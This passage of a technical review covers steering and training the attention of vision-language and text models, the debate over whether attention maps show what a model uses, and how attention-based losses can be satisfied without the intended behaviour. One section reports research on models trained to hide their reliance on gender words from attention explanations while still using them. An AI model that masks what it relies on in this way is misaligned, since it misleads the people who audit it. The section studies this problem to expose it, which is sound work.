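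### Finding the region without a user

Both versions of ControlMLLM need someone to mark the region. InCue estimates it from two signals inside the model. One is the attention A that each image token gets from the text. The other is the sensitivity S, the size of the gradient of the model's uncertainty over the answer options with respect to that image token. The method multiplies the two and rescales the result to sum to 1:

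J = A ⊙ S / Σ_i A_i S_i

In an invented example with four patches, let A be (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and S be (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2). J is then about (0.19, 0.14, 0.57, 0.10), so the third patch becomes the main target, although two others had more attention. InCue next finds the window of the image with the highest total J and increases the values inside it, which gives the target T. The loss is

L = −log ‖A ⊙ T‖_γ

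where γ sets how much the largest products dominate. InCue holds T fixed during each update of the image tokens and recomputes it afterward, usually for six updates. Using the sensitivity alone as the target worked poorly, because that map was nearly uniform and flattened the model's attention.

The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures, and average accuracy over V* and two similar benchmarks. AIF is a recent method that adjusts the model's processing using fixed rules, without optimization.

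| Model and limit on image tokens | V*: original | AIF | InCue | Average: original | AIF | InCue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1,024 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full resolution | 79.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, 3,328 | 70.7 | 74.9 | 79.6 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 70.3 |

V* has only 191 questions, so the lead over AIF in the first row is three correct answers. Wu and colleagues also show every method at its best setting and number of steps, which makes all of them look better. InCue's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 points in the averages is more convincing. Wu and colleagues report that the gains carry over to eight general benchmarks, which would mean that the correction does little harm where it isn't needed. However, all of these tests are multiple-choice, so they can't reveal broken sentences like those ControlMLLM produced when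 its correction was too strong.

### Training with an attention loss

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added an attention loss to ordinary fine-tuning. For each training picture, they build a target distribution P over the image tokens, for example one concentrated on the points where two lines cross. The loss is

L = L_text + λ · (mean over layers of KL(P ‖ Q))

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and Q is the last answer token's attention to the image, averaged over heads.

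| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting where two lines cross | 47.62 | 62.64 | 70.23 |
| Telling whether a line connects two labels | 49.62 | 53.82 | 62.21 |
| Locating a red square in a grid | 6.12 | 28.57 | 44.90 |
| Pointing to an object in a photograph | 16.79 | 26.28 | 35.77 |
| Drawing a box around a described object | 90.05 | 90.65 | 91.45 |

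In the first two tasks, the attention loss gives the model the locations of the crossings or the path of the line. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this information because the answer is only a number or "yes", so the gain could come from the extra information. In the two pointing tasks, the location is the answer, so both forms of training use the same labels. The gains of 16.3 and 9.5 points on these tasks are better evidence that acting on attention helps.

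Applying the loss to all 28 layers worked best for counting crossings. Applying it to only the last layer gave 65.43%, and applying it to layers 13 to 16 gave 63.00%, almost the same as training without the attention loss. Applying it to five heads that already attended strongly to the image gave 64.84%. Training used two A6000 GPUs and changed only small added matrices and the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model.

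A model trained to find squares in grids also became better at pointing in photographs, from 16.79% to 21.98%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered this score slightly. But Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did not test tasks unrelated to location, such as conversation or general knowledge, so it is unknown whether the training weakened the model's other abilities.

The loss also can't correct neglect of the image as a whole. Like the loss that steers video models, it rescales the attention first, so it is zero whenever the attention on the image is spread as the target requires, even if the image gets only 2% of the total. ControlMLLM and InCue rescale in a similar way, so any increase in the model's total attention to the image is a side effect.

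### Rewarding attention

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, include the text in the distribution and don't need a target map. Their starting point is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, here eight, and training makes the better ones more likely. They add the term

L_att = mean over tokens of Â · JSD(p, p_old)

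Here p_old is the model's attention when it wrote the answer, and p is its attention to the same tokens after some training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two are equal. The advantage Â is positive for answers that scored above the average of the eight. Lowering the loss therefore keeps attention close to the pattern it had when writing a good answer and moves it away from the pattern it had when writing a bad one.

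The gradient of this term is zero when p equals p_old, so unlike a loss that specifies where the model should attend, the term can't start a change in attention by itself. It can only hold back or amplify changes that the rest of the training has begun.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO alone lowered its scores on six of eight image benchmarks. With the attention term, the model beat both the original and the GRPO-only version on all eight. On V*, the original scored 70.7, the GRPO-only version 68.6, and the version with the attention term 73.3. The attention term also improved on GRPO alone on six of seven video benchmarks. Many of the differences are only a point or two, and Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Still, the benchmarks include charts and expert knowledge as well as visual search, so this is the best available sign that attention training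 need not harm other visual tasks.

The reinforcement learning took about 120 hours on eight H100 processors. It used only the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, which is one of the weaker choices in Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's test.

Li and colleagues also trained the model to copy the attention of a larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Copying the larger model's outputs and attention gave higher scores than copying its outputs alone on seven of the eight image benchmarks. *ReLoop* (2025) instead uses automatically built maps as targets and penalizes the distance between them and the model's attention.

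Other methods use attention in training without making it a loss. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's attention to the image with the model's attention when given the correct answer, and uses the comparison to set how much credit each token gets for a successful response. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) does something similar for text-only models. Both methods still reward the text, so changing the attention maps does not directly increase the reward.

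### Overwriting the weights

PASTA, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, works on text. The user highlights part of the prompt, such as the final instruction. In selected heads, the method multiplies the attention to every token outside the highlighted part G by 0.01 and rescales each row to sum to 1:

A′_ij = A_ij / C_i for j in G, and 0.01 · A_ij / C_i otherwise

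C_i is the number that makes the row sum to 1. If an instruction has 5% of the attention in a head, its share becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or 84%.

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and the results depend heavily on which ones are steered. When the task was to produce JSON, a structured data format, steering all of them gave worse results than steering none. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads on each task and kept those that ranked highly on all four. This left between 25 and 86 heads. The selection has to be done only once per model, but for LLaMA-7B it takes about four million test runs. A smaller trial with 200 examples lost little accuracy.

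The table gives results for LLaMA-7B on 5,000 test examples per task. "Examples in prompt" means the prompt included three solved examples. For the "new task" column, the researchers chose the heads using only the other three tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompt | Examples in prompt | PASTA, new task | PASTA, known task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.00 | 84.85 | 88.16 | 96.64 |
| Correct occupation in the JSON | 54.94 | 73.58 | 49.08 | 85.09 |
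| "He" and "she" changed to "they" | 71.84 | 59.06 | 83.65 | 96.42 |
| Occupation found in a biography | 87.36 | 88.79 | 93.54 | 95.28 |
| New fact preferred to an outdated one | 58.50 | 87.45 | 98.82 | 99.60 |

These gains are much larger than any attention loss has achieved at test time, partly because LLaMA-7B had not been trained to follow instructions. Vicuna, a version with that training, already changed 95.7% of the pronouns correctly without PASTA. PASTA still raised Vicuna's JSON score from 65.4% to 90.5% with heads chosen for that task, but only to 66.1% with the general set.

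PASTA also reduced accuracy on a new task. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often than with a plain prompt, but gave the right occupation less often. GPT-J, an older model, did even worse. With PASTA, 91.5% of its outputs were valid JSON, but only 18.6% named the right occupation, down from 25.1%. The model followed the highlighted instruction but neglected the biography. One of LLaMA-7B's outputs gave a journalist's age as 25, an age the biography doesn't mention.

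Fluency also fell. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the variety of word sequences, which is low when a text repeats itself. On the pronoun task, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 6.10 to 5.43, and to 4.62 when the task was new. GPT-J's score fell from 5.91 to 3.00 on the new task, the lowest score the researchers accepted.

Directly editing attention to images has similar difficulties. Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Attention to details, logits to truth*, point out that strengthening every image token also strengthens the irrelevant ones, so they favor tokens that match the text. *CAI* (2025) instead edits heads that respond strongly to caption requests. The study of 500 LLaVA captions found that correcting every step over-corrects words for which the model was already using the image.

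### Why overwriting is the stronger rival here

In image generators, multiplying a missing word's attention map did little because the map had no region where the object could form. A text answer has no layout, and putting more attention weight on the highlighted words can supply the information the model needs to predict the next token. This may be why PASTA's simple edit works so well.

In ControlMLLM's comparison, editing attention directly reduced LLaVA's accuracy on objects to 36.2%, which seems to contradict this. But that baseline added 10 to the marked region's scores before the softmax, which multiplies the region's weight relative to other tokens by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. PASTA uses a factor of 100, and only in selected heads. A score far below 50% on questions with two options also suggests that the model often named neither. The comparison shows that crude editing fails, but it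 doesn't show that using a gradient is better than careful editing. The comparison between InCue and AIF is fairer, and InCue's modest lead favors optimization.

For text-only models, direct editing has much stronger support than attention losses, whose tests here all involve images. One difficulty with using attention losses on text is specifying the target attention map. A box can show where the answer to a visual question lies, but nobody can draw the right map for "answer in JSON", because some tokens of the answer should depend on the instruction and others on the biography, in a balance that changes from word to word.

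It is also unclear which layers and heads a loss should use. ControlMLLM++ favors the middle layers, which were the least useful in Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's training. PASTA can find which heads to use by testing every one, because each test needs only a normal run of the model. Testing heads for a loss would also require computing gradients each time.

The problem is worse when a model writes token by token, because each token could require a new optimization. ControlMLLM avoids repeated optimization by running it only before the first token, when attention to the image is still strong, but that attention fades in later tokens. Its five updates add roughly 2 seconds. Repeating them for all 436 tokens in its longer test answer would take about 15 minutes, while the unmodified model writes that answer in less than 6 seconds.

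## Does an attention map show what the model is using?

The methods described so far all treat an attention map as a sign of what a model is using. Several years before Attend-and-Excite, researchers were arguing over whether this is justified. They distinguished faithful explanations, which identify what the model used, from plausible ones, which only look convincing to people.

### The case against attention

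Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested text models built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a state vector for each word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from that sum.

One could explain a model's prediction about a film review by highlighting the words with the most attention. Jain and Wallace argued that if such an explanation is faithful, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to a different prediction.

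To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention and again by the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to each word. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews from IMDB, the average τ was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. For posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. Attention also agreed poorly with how much deleting each word on its own changed the prediction.

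Agreement was much higher in a simpler model that processes each word separately, with a τ of about 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the BiLSTM because its state for one word also contains information about other words.

For the other test, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01. Weights that favored "was" instead produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but hardly changed the prediction. The difference they found was often close to the maximum possible.

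For example, suppose that three words would give scores of 2, 2 and −1 if each received all the attention. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also give 1.7, although they highlight a different word.

There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, moving its attention to other words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records provide most of the evidence, so other words can't take their place.

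### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the alternative weights. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce those weights.

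Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The classifier reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 tokens, to one number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both concerns as possible limits of their work.

One of several tests proposed in the reply replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. On news articles about business and world affairs, this lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and set such datasets aside. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned attention did matter there.

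They then trained a complete model to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. Its loss was

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the new model a and the original model b. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for, the new attention had to come from one model that worked on every text.

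On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention was 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention could vary less than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

Finally, they gave fixed attention weights from different sources to a simple classifier that processes each word on its own. If the weights identify important words, they should help this classifier too.

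| F1 of the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention helped on all four datasets, while the imitating model's attention was worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that, in normal training, attention learns something real about which words matter.

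The test is less informative about faithfulness because the simple classifier receives only the word "was", while a BiLSTM's state for "was" can contain information from "waste". The imitating model could therefore rely on attention to that state even if the same attention is useless to the simple classifier.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide plausible explanations, but warn researchers against looking to it for "one true, faithful interpretation".

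### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words that they needed. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

R = −λ log(1 − total attention on the listed words)

In one task, a model read short biographies and had to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers selected the biographies so that gender was a useful clue, and they penalized attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." A BiLSTM trained without the penalty was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on these words. With the penalty, its accuracy was the same, but the words' share of attention fell to 0.08%. When the researchers anonymized the gender words, the model reached only 93.3%, so the penalized model was probably still using them. People who saw such attention maps believed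 that the model did not rely on gender.

Hiding attention sometimes lowered accuracy. In another task, only one sentence of the text contained the information needed for the answer. Attention on that sentence fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Pruthi and colleagues looked for ways information could get past the penalty. Recurrent connections can carry it from a listed word into the states of neighboring words, which the model can attend to without penalty. When the researchers blocked this route, models tended to make the vectors of the listed words larger, which compensates for their small attention weights. Low attention therefore doesn't prove that a model is ignoring a word.

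### How much of this applies to transformers?

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerns BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. Pruthi and colleagues also trained BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, with their penalty, but the results of the alternative-weights experiments should be applied to transformers with more care.

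The results of those experiments depend partly on how little the model has to output. A classifier with two classes produces one number, so many sets of weights can lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights disturbed question answering more than classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train imitating models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention. This suggests that the result for classifiers is not general, though imitating models with different attention may still exist for these tasks.

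An image generator outputs thousands of numbers, which leaves much less freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output. Prompt-to-Prompt also showed directly that replacing the cross-attention maps changes the layout. These attention weights are therefore not interchangeable in the way they were for the film review.

However, transformers share the other problem, the mixing of words. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder does the mixing, and Chen and colleagues still got animals after hiding the vectors of every word in the prompt. A map labeled "frog" therefore shows which parts of the picture draw on the vector at that word's position, but it doesn't show every way information about the frog reaches the picture.

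### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight says how much of a token's value vector a patch receives, but not what the vector contains. If the vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 delivers almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the weight, f(x) is the vector that the token supplies after the layer has transformed it, and the bars stand for length.

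In the toy example from the first section, one patch gave weights of 0.67 to "cat", 0.24 to "and" and 0.09 to "frog". Their values were (10, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 10), with lengths of 10, 2.8 and 10. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value gives 6.7, about 0.7 and 0.9. So "frog" contributes more than "and", although it has less than half the weight. A map of these products would rank the two words in the opposite order from the attention map.

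This measure still covers only one layer. Each layer adds its output to the patch's current state, and a later layer can cancel that addition. If cross-attention adds (0, 0.9) to a patch and the next layer adds (0, −0.9), "frog" has no lasting effect through this route, but its attention weight and the length of its contribution remain the same.

Averaging over heads hides further differences. Suppose one of ten heads gives "frog" a weight of 0.9 and the other nine give it nothing. The average is 0.09, the same as if all ten heads gave it 0.09. In the first case, one head may be determining where the frog appears, while in the second the whole layer may be making almost no use of the word. Attend-and-Excite averages over heads and layers, so it can't distinguish these cases.

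### Testing heads by intervening on them

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined what the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1 respond to. They chose 34 concepts, such as color, material and animals, and listed ten words for each. While the model generated 2,100 pictures, they compared every head's image queries with the keys of 34 words, one per concept. At each denoising step, they added one point to each head's score for the concept whose word got the most attention from that head.

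The result for each concept is a Head Relevance Vector, a list of 128 scores that measure how often each head attended most to that concept. These scores come from attention, so on their own they have the weaknesses just described. Park and colleagues therefore tested them by changing the heads and examining the resulting images.

Their test multiplies the attention maps of the prompt's words by −2, in one head after another. For a prompt that mentioned copper, the copper look was gone once they had changed the 11 heads that scored highest for material. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads, it stayed visible until they had changed 71. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 such heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the highest-scoring ones, but remained visible until 711 when they started with the lowest. The similarity between pictures and concept words, measured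 with CLIP on 30 to 150 pictures per data point, also fell faster when they changed the highest-scoring heads first.

This is stronger evidence than a map that looks right, because the scores predicted the effect of an intervention. But multiplying by −2 reverses and doubles a head's contribution instead of switching it off, so the test shows which heads can remove a concept from the picture. Multiplying by 0 would show more directly which heads the picture normally depends on.

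The scores are also useful for steering. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a color. Park and colleagues rescaled the word's maps to favor the color heads over the plant heads. Across ten prompts with similarly ambiguous words, the rate at which people saw the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

Combining the scores with Attend-and-Excite raised the similarity between prompt and caption from 0.705 to 0.749 on prompts with two animals. The scaling factors average 1 over the heads, so the method shifts emphasis between heads instead of raising it everywhere. The gain suggests that averaging all the heads equally discards useful information.

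### Can the maps predict a missing object?

DAAM, a method from 2022, combines a word's cross-attention maps from across the image generator Stable Diffusion and compares the result with a segmentation of the object in the finished picture. The two tend to overlap fairly well for nouns, which supports using the maps to locate objects that the model has drawn. But a map could match a frog's outline because attention placed the frog there, or because patches that already look like a frog attend to the word "frog". Overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations, and it provides little evidence about words whose objects are missing.

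In the Delta-K paper, Wang and colleagues found that concepts missing from Stable Diffusion 3.5's final picture had weaker attention from the beginning of generation. Attention measured at the second denoising step predicted omission with an AUC of about 0.78.

An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.78 means that, given a random concept that will be missing and a random one that will appear, the measurement ranks the pair correctly about 78% of the time. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect predictor 100%.

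An AUC of 0.78 is far from certainty about a single picture. Suppose that 20 of every 100 concepts go missing, and that the measurements for missing and present concepts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the two averages would catch about 14 of the 20 missing concepts and wrongly flag about 23 of the 80 others, so fewer than two in five flags would be right. Delta-K itself finds missing concepts by having another model inspect a preview picture.

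The signal is also weaker in the older architecture, SDXL, where the AUC peaked at about 0.64 and varied little over the denoising steps. Wang and colleagues don't say how many pictures either figure is based on, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. Still, the SDXL result is a reason not to assume that attention predicts neglect equally well in every model.

Wang and colleagues also argue that missing concepts have scattered attention, because their maps have a higher coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). But this coefficient doesn't depend on where the bright patches are, so it can't show that attention is scattered. For example, a map that is 1 on a tenth of the patches and 0 elsewhere has a coefficient of 3 whether the bright patches form one compact region or isolated dots. The paper's example heatmaps do show attention becoming more concentrated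 after correction, but the measurements establish only that the maps of missing concepts are weaker and more uneven relative to their mean.

### Does correcting neglect make the maps faithful?

Chefer and colleagues make a stronger claim about Attend-and-Excite. They say the uncorrected map for a missing frog is misleading because it highlights regions with no frog in them. After correction, the maps for the cat and the frog highlight the right animals, so they "can now be considered a faithful explanation".

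Here "faithful" means that a map shows where the subject is in the picture, whereas Jain and Wallace used the word for an explanation of why a model produced its output. By their standard, the uncorrected map isn't necessarily unfaithful, because it may correctly record where the model sent the little information it took from "frog", even though no frog appeared. A map can also mark an animal's location correctly without showing everything that produced the animal there. Chefer and Wolf, two members of the team, had argued in earlier work on relevance maps that raw attention is not enough as an explanation.

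The claim about location is reasonable but untested. Chefer and colleagues support it with example pictures instead of a measurement over many images. The optimization also targeted the corrected map, so a high peak for "frog" is partly guaranteed. Such a peak can mislead. In their ablation without the smoothing step, the map for "crown" had a very high value on a small part of a rabbit's head, but the picture had no full crown. Smoothing reduced this problem in their examples, but they don't report how often a high peak still occurs without the object.

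The agreement is not merely circular, for two reasons. The loss rewards a peak anywhere in the map, so it doesn't require the peak to fall on the frog. The updates also stop halfway through generation, so the loss doesn't directly optimize the maps from later steps.

An independent check of location could build on both. A segmentation model without access to the attention maps would locate the frog in a large set of corrected pictures. Researchers would then compare the model's outlines of the frog with maps from the later steps and from layers that the loss did not use, such as those on the 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 grids. The set should include pictures in which the correction failed. If the maps look just as convincing there, researchers can no longer use them to tell whether the frog is present.

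Checking what the model used requires an intervention. One could save the latent after an early update, then denoise it several times without further updates. One run would remove attention to "frog" from the patches brightest in that word's map, and another would remove the same total amount from randomly chosen patches. If the map is faithful, the first change should damage the frog much more. A third run would remove attention to "frog" everywhere. If the frog still appeared, the model would be getting it from the latent or from other vectors in the prompt, and the map for "frog" would be an incomplete explanation even if it matched the frog's outline exactly.

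## Can a model satisfy the loss without using the neglected input?

An attention loss is useful only while the attention map and the behavior it stands for change together, and optimization can change the map without changing the behavior. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In ordinary generation, strong attention to "crown" is some evidence that the picture has a crown. Once gradient descent acts on that attention directly, any change to the latent that raises it will lower the loss, even if the picture has no crown.

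Using attention maps as a loss signal can go wrong in two ways. The signal can improve while the behavior stays the same, as when the map for "crown" has a bright peak but the generated picture has no crown. The behavior can also improve for an unintended reason, as when a model answers more questions about pictures correctly without making more use of the pictures. This second failure is easy to misread because the reported score goes up.

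### A peak without a crown

When Chefer and colleagues tested Attend-and-Excite without its smoothing step, a single patch that resembled part of the subject was enough to satisfy the loss. Attention for "crown" was very high on a small part of a rabbit's head, but no full crown appeared. With the prompt "a dog and squirrel", attention for "dog" was high on a silhouette with a dog-like head, but the picture had no full dog.

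The smoothing filter makes this harder. It takes a weighted average of a patch and its eight neighbors, with weights proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the center. With σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.619 for the center, 0.084 for each of the four neighbors that share an edge with it, and 0.011 for each of the four corners.

One patch alone cannot reach the final threshold of 0.8 at step 20. If a patch has the highest possible value, 1.0, and its neighbors all have 0, the smoothed value is about 0.62. If the four edge neighbors have 0.6 each, they add 4 × 0.084 × 0.6 = 0.20, which raises the smoothed peak to about 0.82, above the threshold.

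The filter guarantees nothing beyond that. Five patches cover only 2% of the 16 × 16 grid, and the loss doesn't require them to form a crown. An isolated peak still passes the threshold of 0.5 at step 10. Even a larger bright area may reflect little attention. In the earlier example, a patch that gave a word only 6% of its raw attention had a value of about 0.85 after the second softmax. A three-by-three block of such patches would pass.

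With a stronger filter (σ = 1 and the same window), an isolated peak would be smoothed to 0.20, and all eight neighbors would need values of about 0.75 for the smoothed peak to reach the threshold. Fragments would then fail more often, but so would real objects that are small in the picture.

Learned losses have the same weakness. In the relation leakage described earlier, traces of a word such as "left" satisfied a spatial loss regardless of where the objects were.

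### Right answers from random cues

The best-known case of improvement for the wrong reason comes from visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question and chooses an answer from a long list. Such models often guess from the question's wording, since most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalizes this guessing by rearranging an older dataset, VQAv2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

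Two methods, HINT and SCR, add an explanation loss to make a model rely on the right part of the picture. Both start from the sensitivity of an answer a to a picture region v_i,

S(a, v_i) = sum of the entries of ∂P(a)/∂v_i

where P(a) is the probability of the answer and v_i is the list of numbers that describes the region. HINT penalizes the model if S ranks the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalizes it if an unimportant region has a higher S for the correct answer than an important one. It also penalizes cases in which the most influential region for the correct answer has an even higher S for a wrong answer. Both methods improved the accuracy of a standard model, UpDn, by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CPv2.

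Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless cues. In one version, they inverted the human scores, so the loss favored irrelevant regions. In another, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1. In a third, they redrew the random scores on every pass through the data, so the loss did not consistently favor the same regions. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

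| Cues | HINT, training set (%) | HINT, test set (%) | SCR, training set (%) | SCR, test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted human | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The choice of cues changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and these differences were not statistically significant. The human annotations therefore can't explain the gain.

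Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularization: the extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points. A model that relies less on which answers were common in training does better on VQA-CPv2, because those answers are no longer common in the test set. On VQAv2, where they are still common, HINT and SCR with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. HINT and SCR brought small gains on VQAv2 when the researchers fine-tuned on the whole training set, but the VQA-CPv2 results come from fine-tuning only on examples with cues.

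To test this account, they replaced the explanation loss with a penalty that contains no information about the picture:

L = BCE(p, a) + BCE(p, 0)

Here p is the list of predicted scores for all answers, a is the list of correct scores, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, computed separately for each answer. For an answer with a correct score of 1, the two terms add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so the penalty discourages confidence even in correct answers. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the dataset gave 48.9% on the test, between the results for HINT and SCR.

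Human cues moved the models' sensitivity somewhat toward the right regions, but accuracy rose just as much without that shift. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the highest sensitivity for a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. With human cues, it fell outside those three for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, and both rates were higher with the useless cues.

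The benchmark made such gains easy to get. Teney and colleagues, three of whom also ran the random-cue study, point out that answer frequencies in the training and test sets are roughly inverse, so if "yes" is common in training, "no" is common in the test. Most researchers had also used the test set to choose their settings, because the dataset has no official validation set. Very simple baselines, including one that drew answers at random, beat the best published methods on some types of question.

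### Was the evidence in the input at all?

The random-cue result does not hold for every explanation loss. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trains the model to answer correctly when it receives only the regions that people marked as important, and to be uncertain when it receives only the others. It also aligns the model's importance scores with the human ones and pushes the scores of unimportant regions toward zero. On a dataset of artificial scenes, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points when the test answers had a different distribution from the training answers, and random annotations did not reproduce the improvement.

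Ying and colleagues also found that agreement between a model's explanations and human ones correlated with higher accuracy only when the model's explanations were faithful. Explanations that were only plausible did not help predict whether the answer was right.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) raised a more basic objection to the earlier tests. Models such as UpDn receive descriptions of objects found by a detector instead of the raw picture, and the detector may miss or misidentify the cow that a question is about. In experiments on GQA, another dataset of questions about pictures, only 30% of the training questions came with all the necessary visual information. For test questions, the share was 27% when the answers were distributed as in training and 26% when they were not.

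The cues were also unreliable. Researchers usually counted a detected object as relevant if it overlapped the right part of the picture, even if the detector had misidentified it. This gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the content to match, the average fell to 2.6. If the cues for VQA-CPv2 had similar faults, some of the "human" cues were wrong, which would help explain why random cues did equally well.

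Reich and Schultz added missing objects to the training data and corrected misidentified ones. They then compared UpDn with and without each loss on questions whose answers were distributed differently from the training answers. The table shows how many points each loss added to accuracy.

| Loss | Usual training, all test questions | Corrected training, only questions with complete visual information |
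|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.8 |

Of these, attention alignment is the most similar to the attention losses in earlier sections, because it compares the model's attention weights with the human scores. Its effect went from slightly harmful to clearly useful. Still, the corrected data helped at least as much as any loss. Without an added loss, the corrected data raised accuracy on the questions with complete information from 55.9% to 62.5%.

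This comparison did not include random cues, so regularization could account for part of the gains. Some evidence suggests it does not account for all of them. With the corrected data, cues that matched in content outperformed cues that matched only in location by 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention alignment. For HINT and SCR, the difference was less than a point.

However, on VQA-HAT, a dataset with human attention maps for questions that often need common sense, better use of the relevant regions did not consistently raise accuracy. Reich and Schultz caution that the dataset's annotations, which cover only 80 kinds of object, made a proper correction difficult. Their reply therefore shows that explanation losses can help when the input contains the evidence and the cues identify it correctly, but not that HINT and SCR worked as intended on VQA-CPv2.

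*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) gives another reason to distrust accuracy as evidence that a model uses the picture. On four tests where the distribution of answers differs from training, including VQA-CPv2, models answered between 28% and 40% of all questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects. On the GQA version, models gave about two thirds of their correct answers this way.

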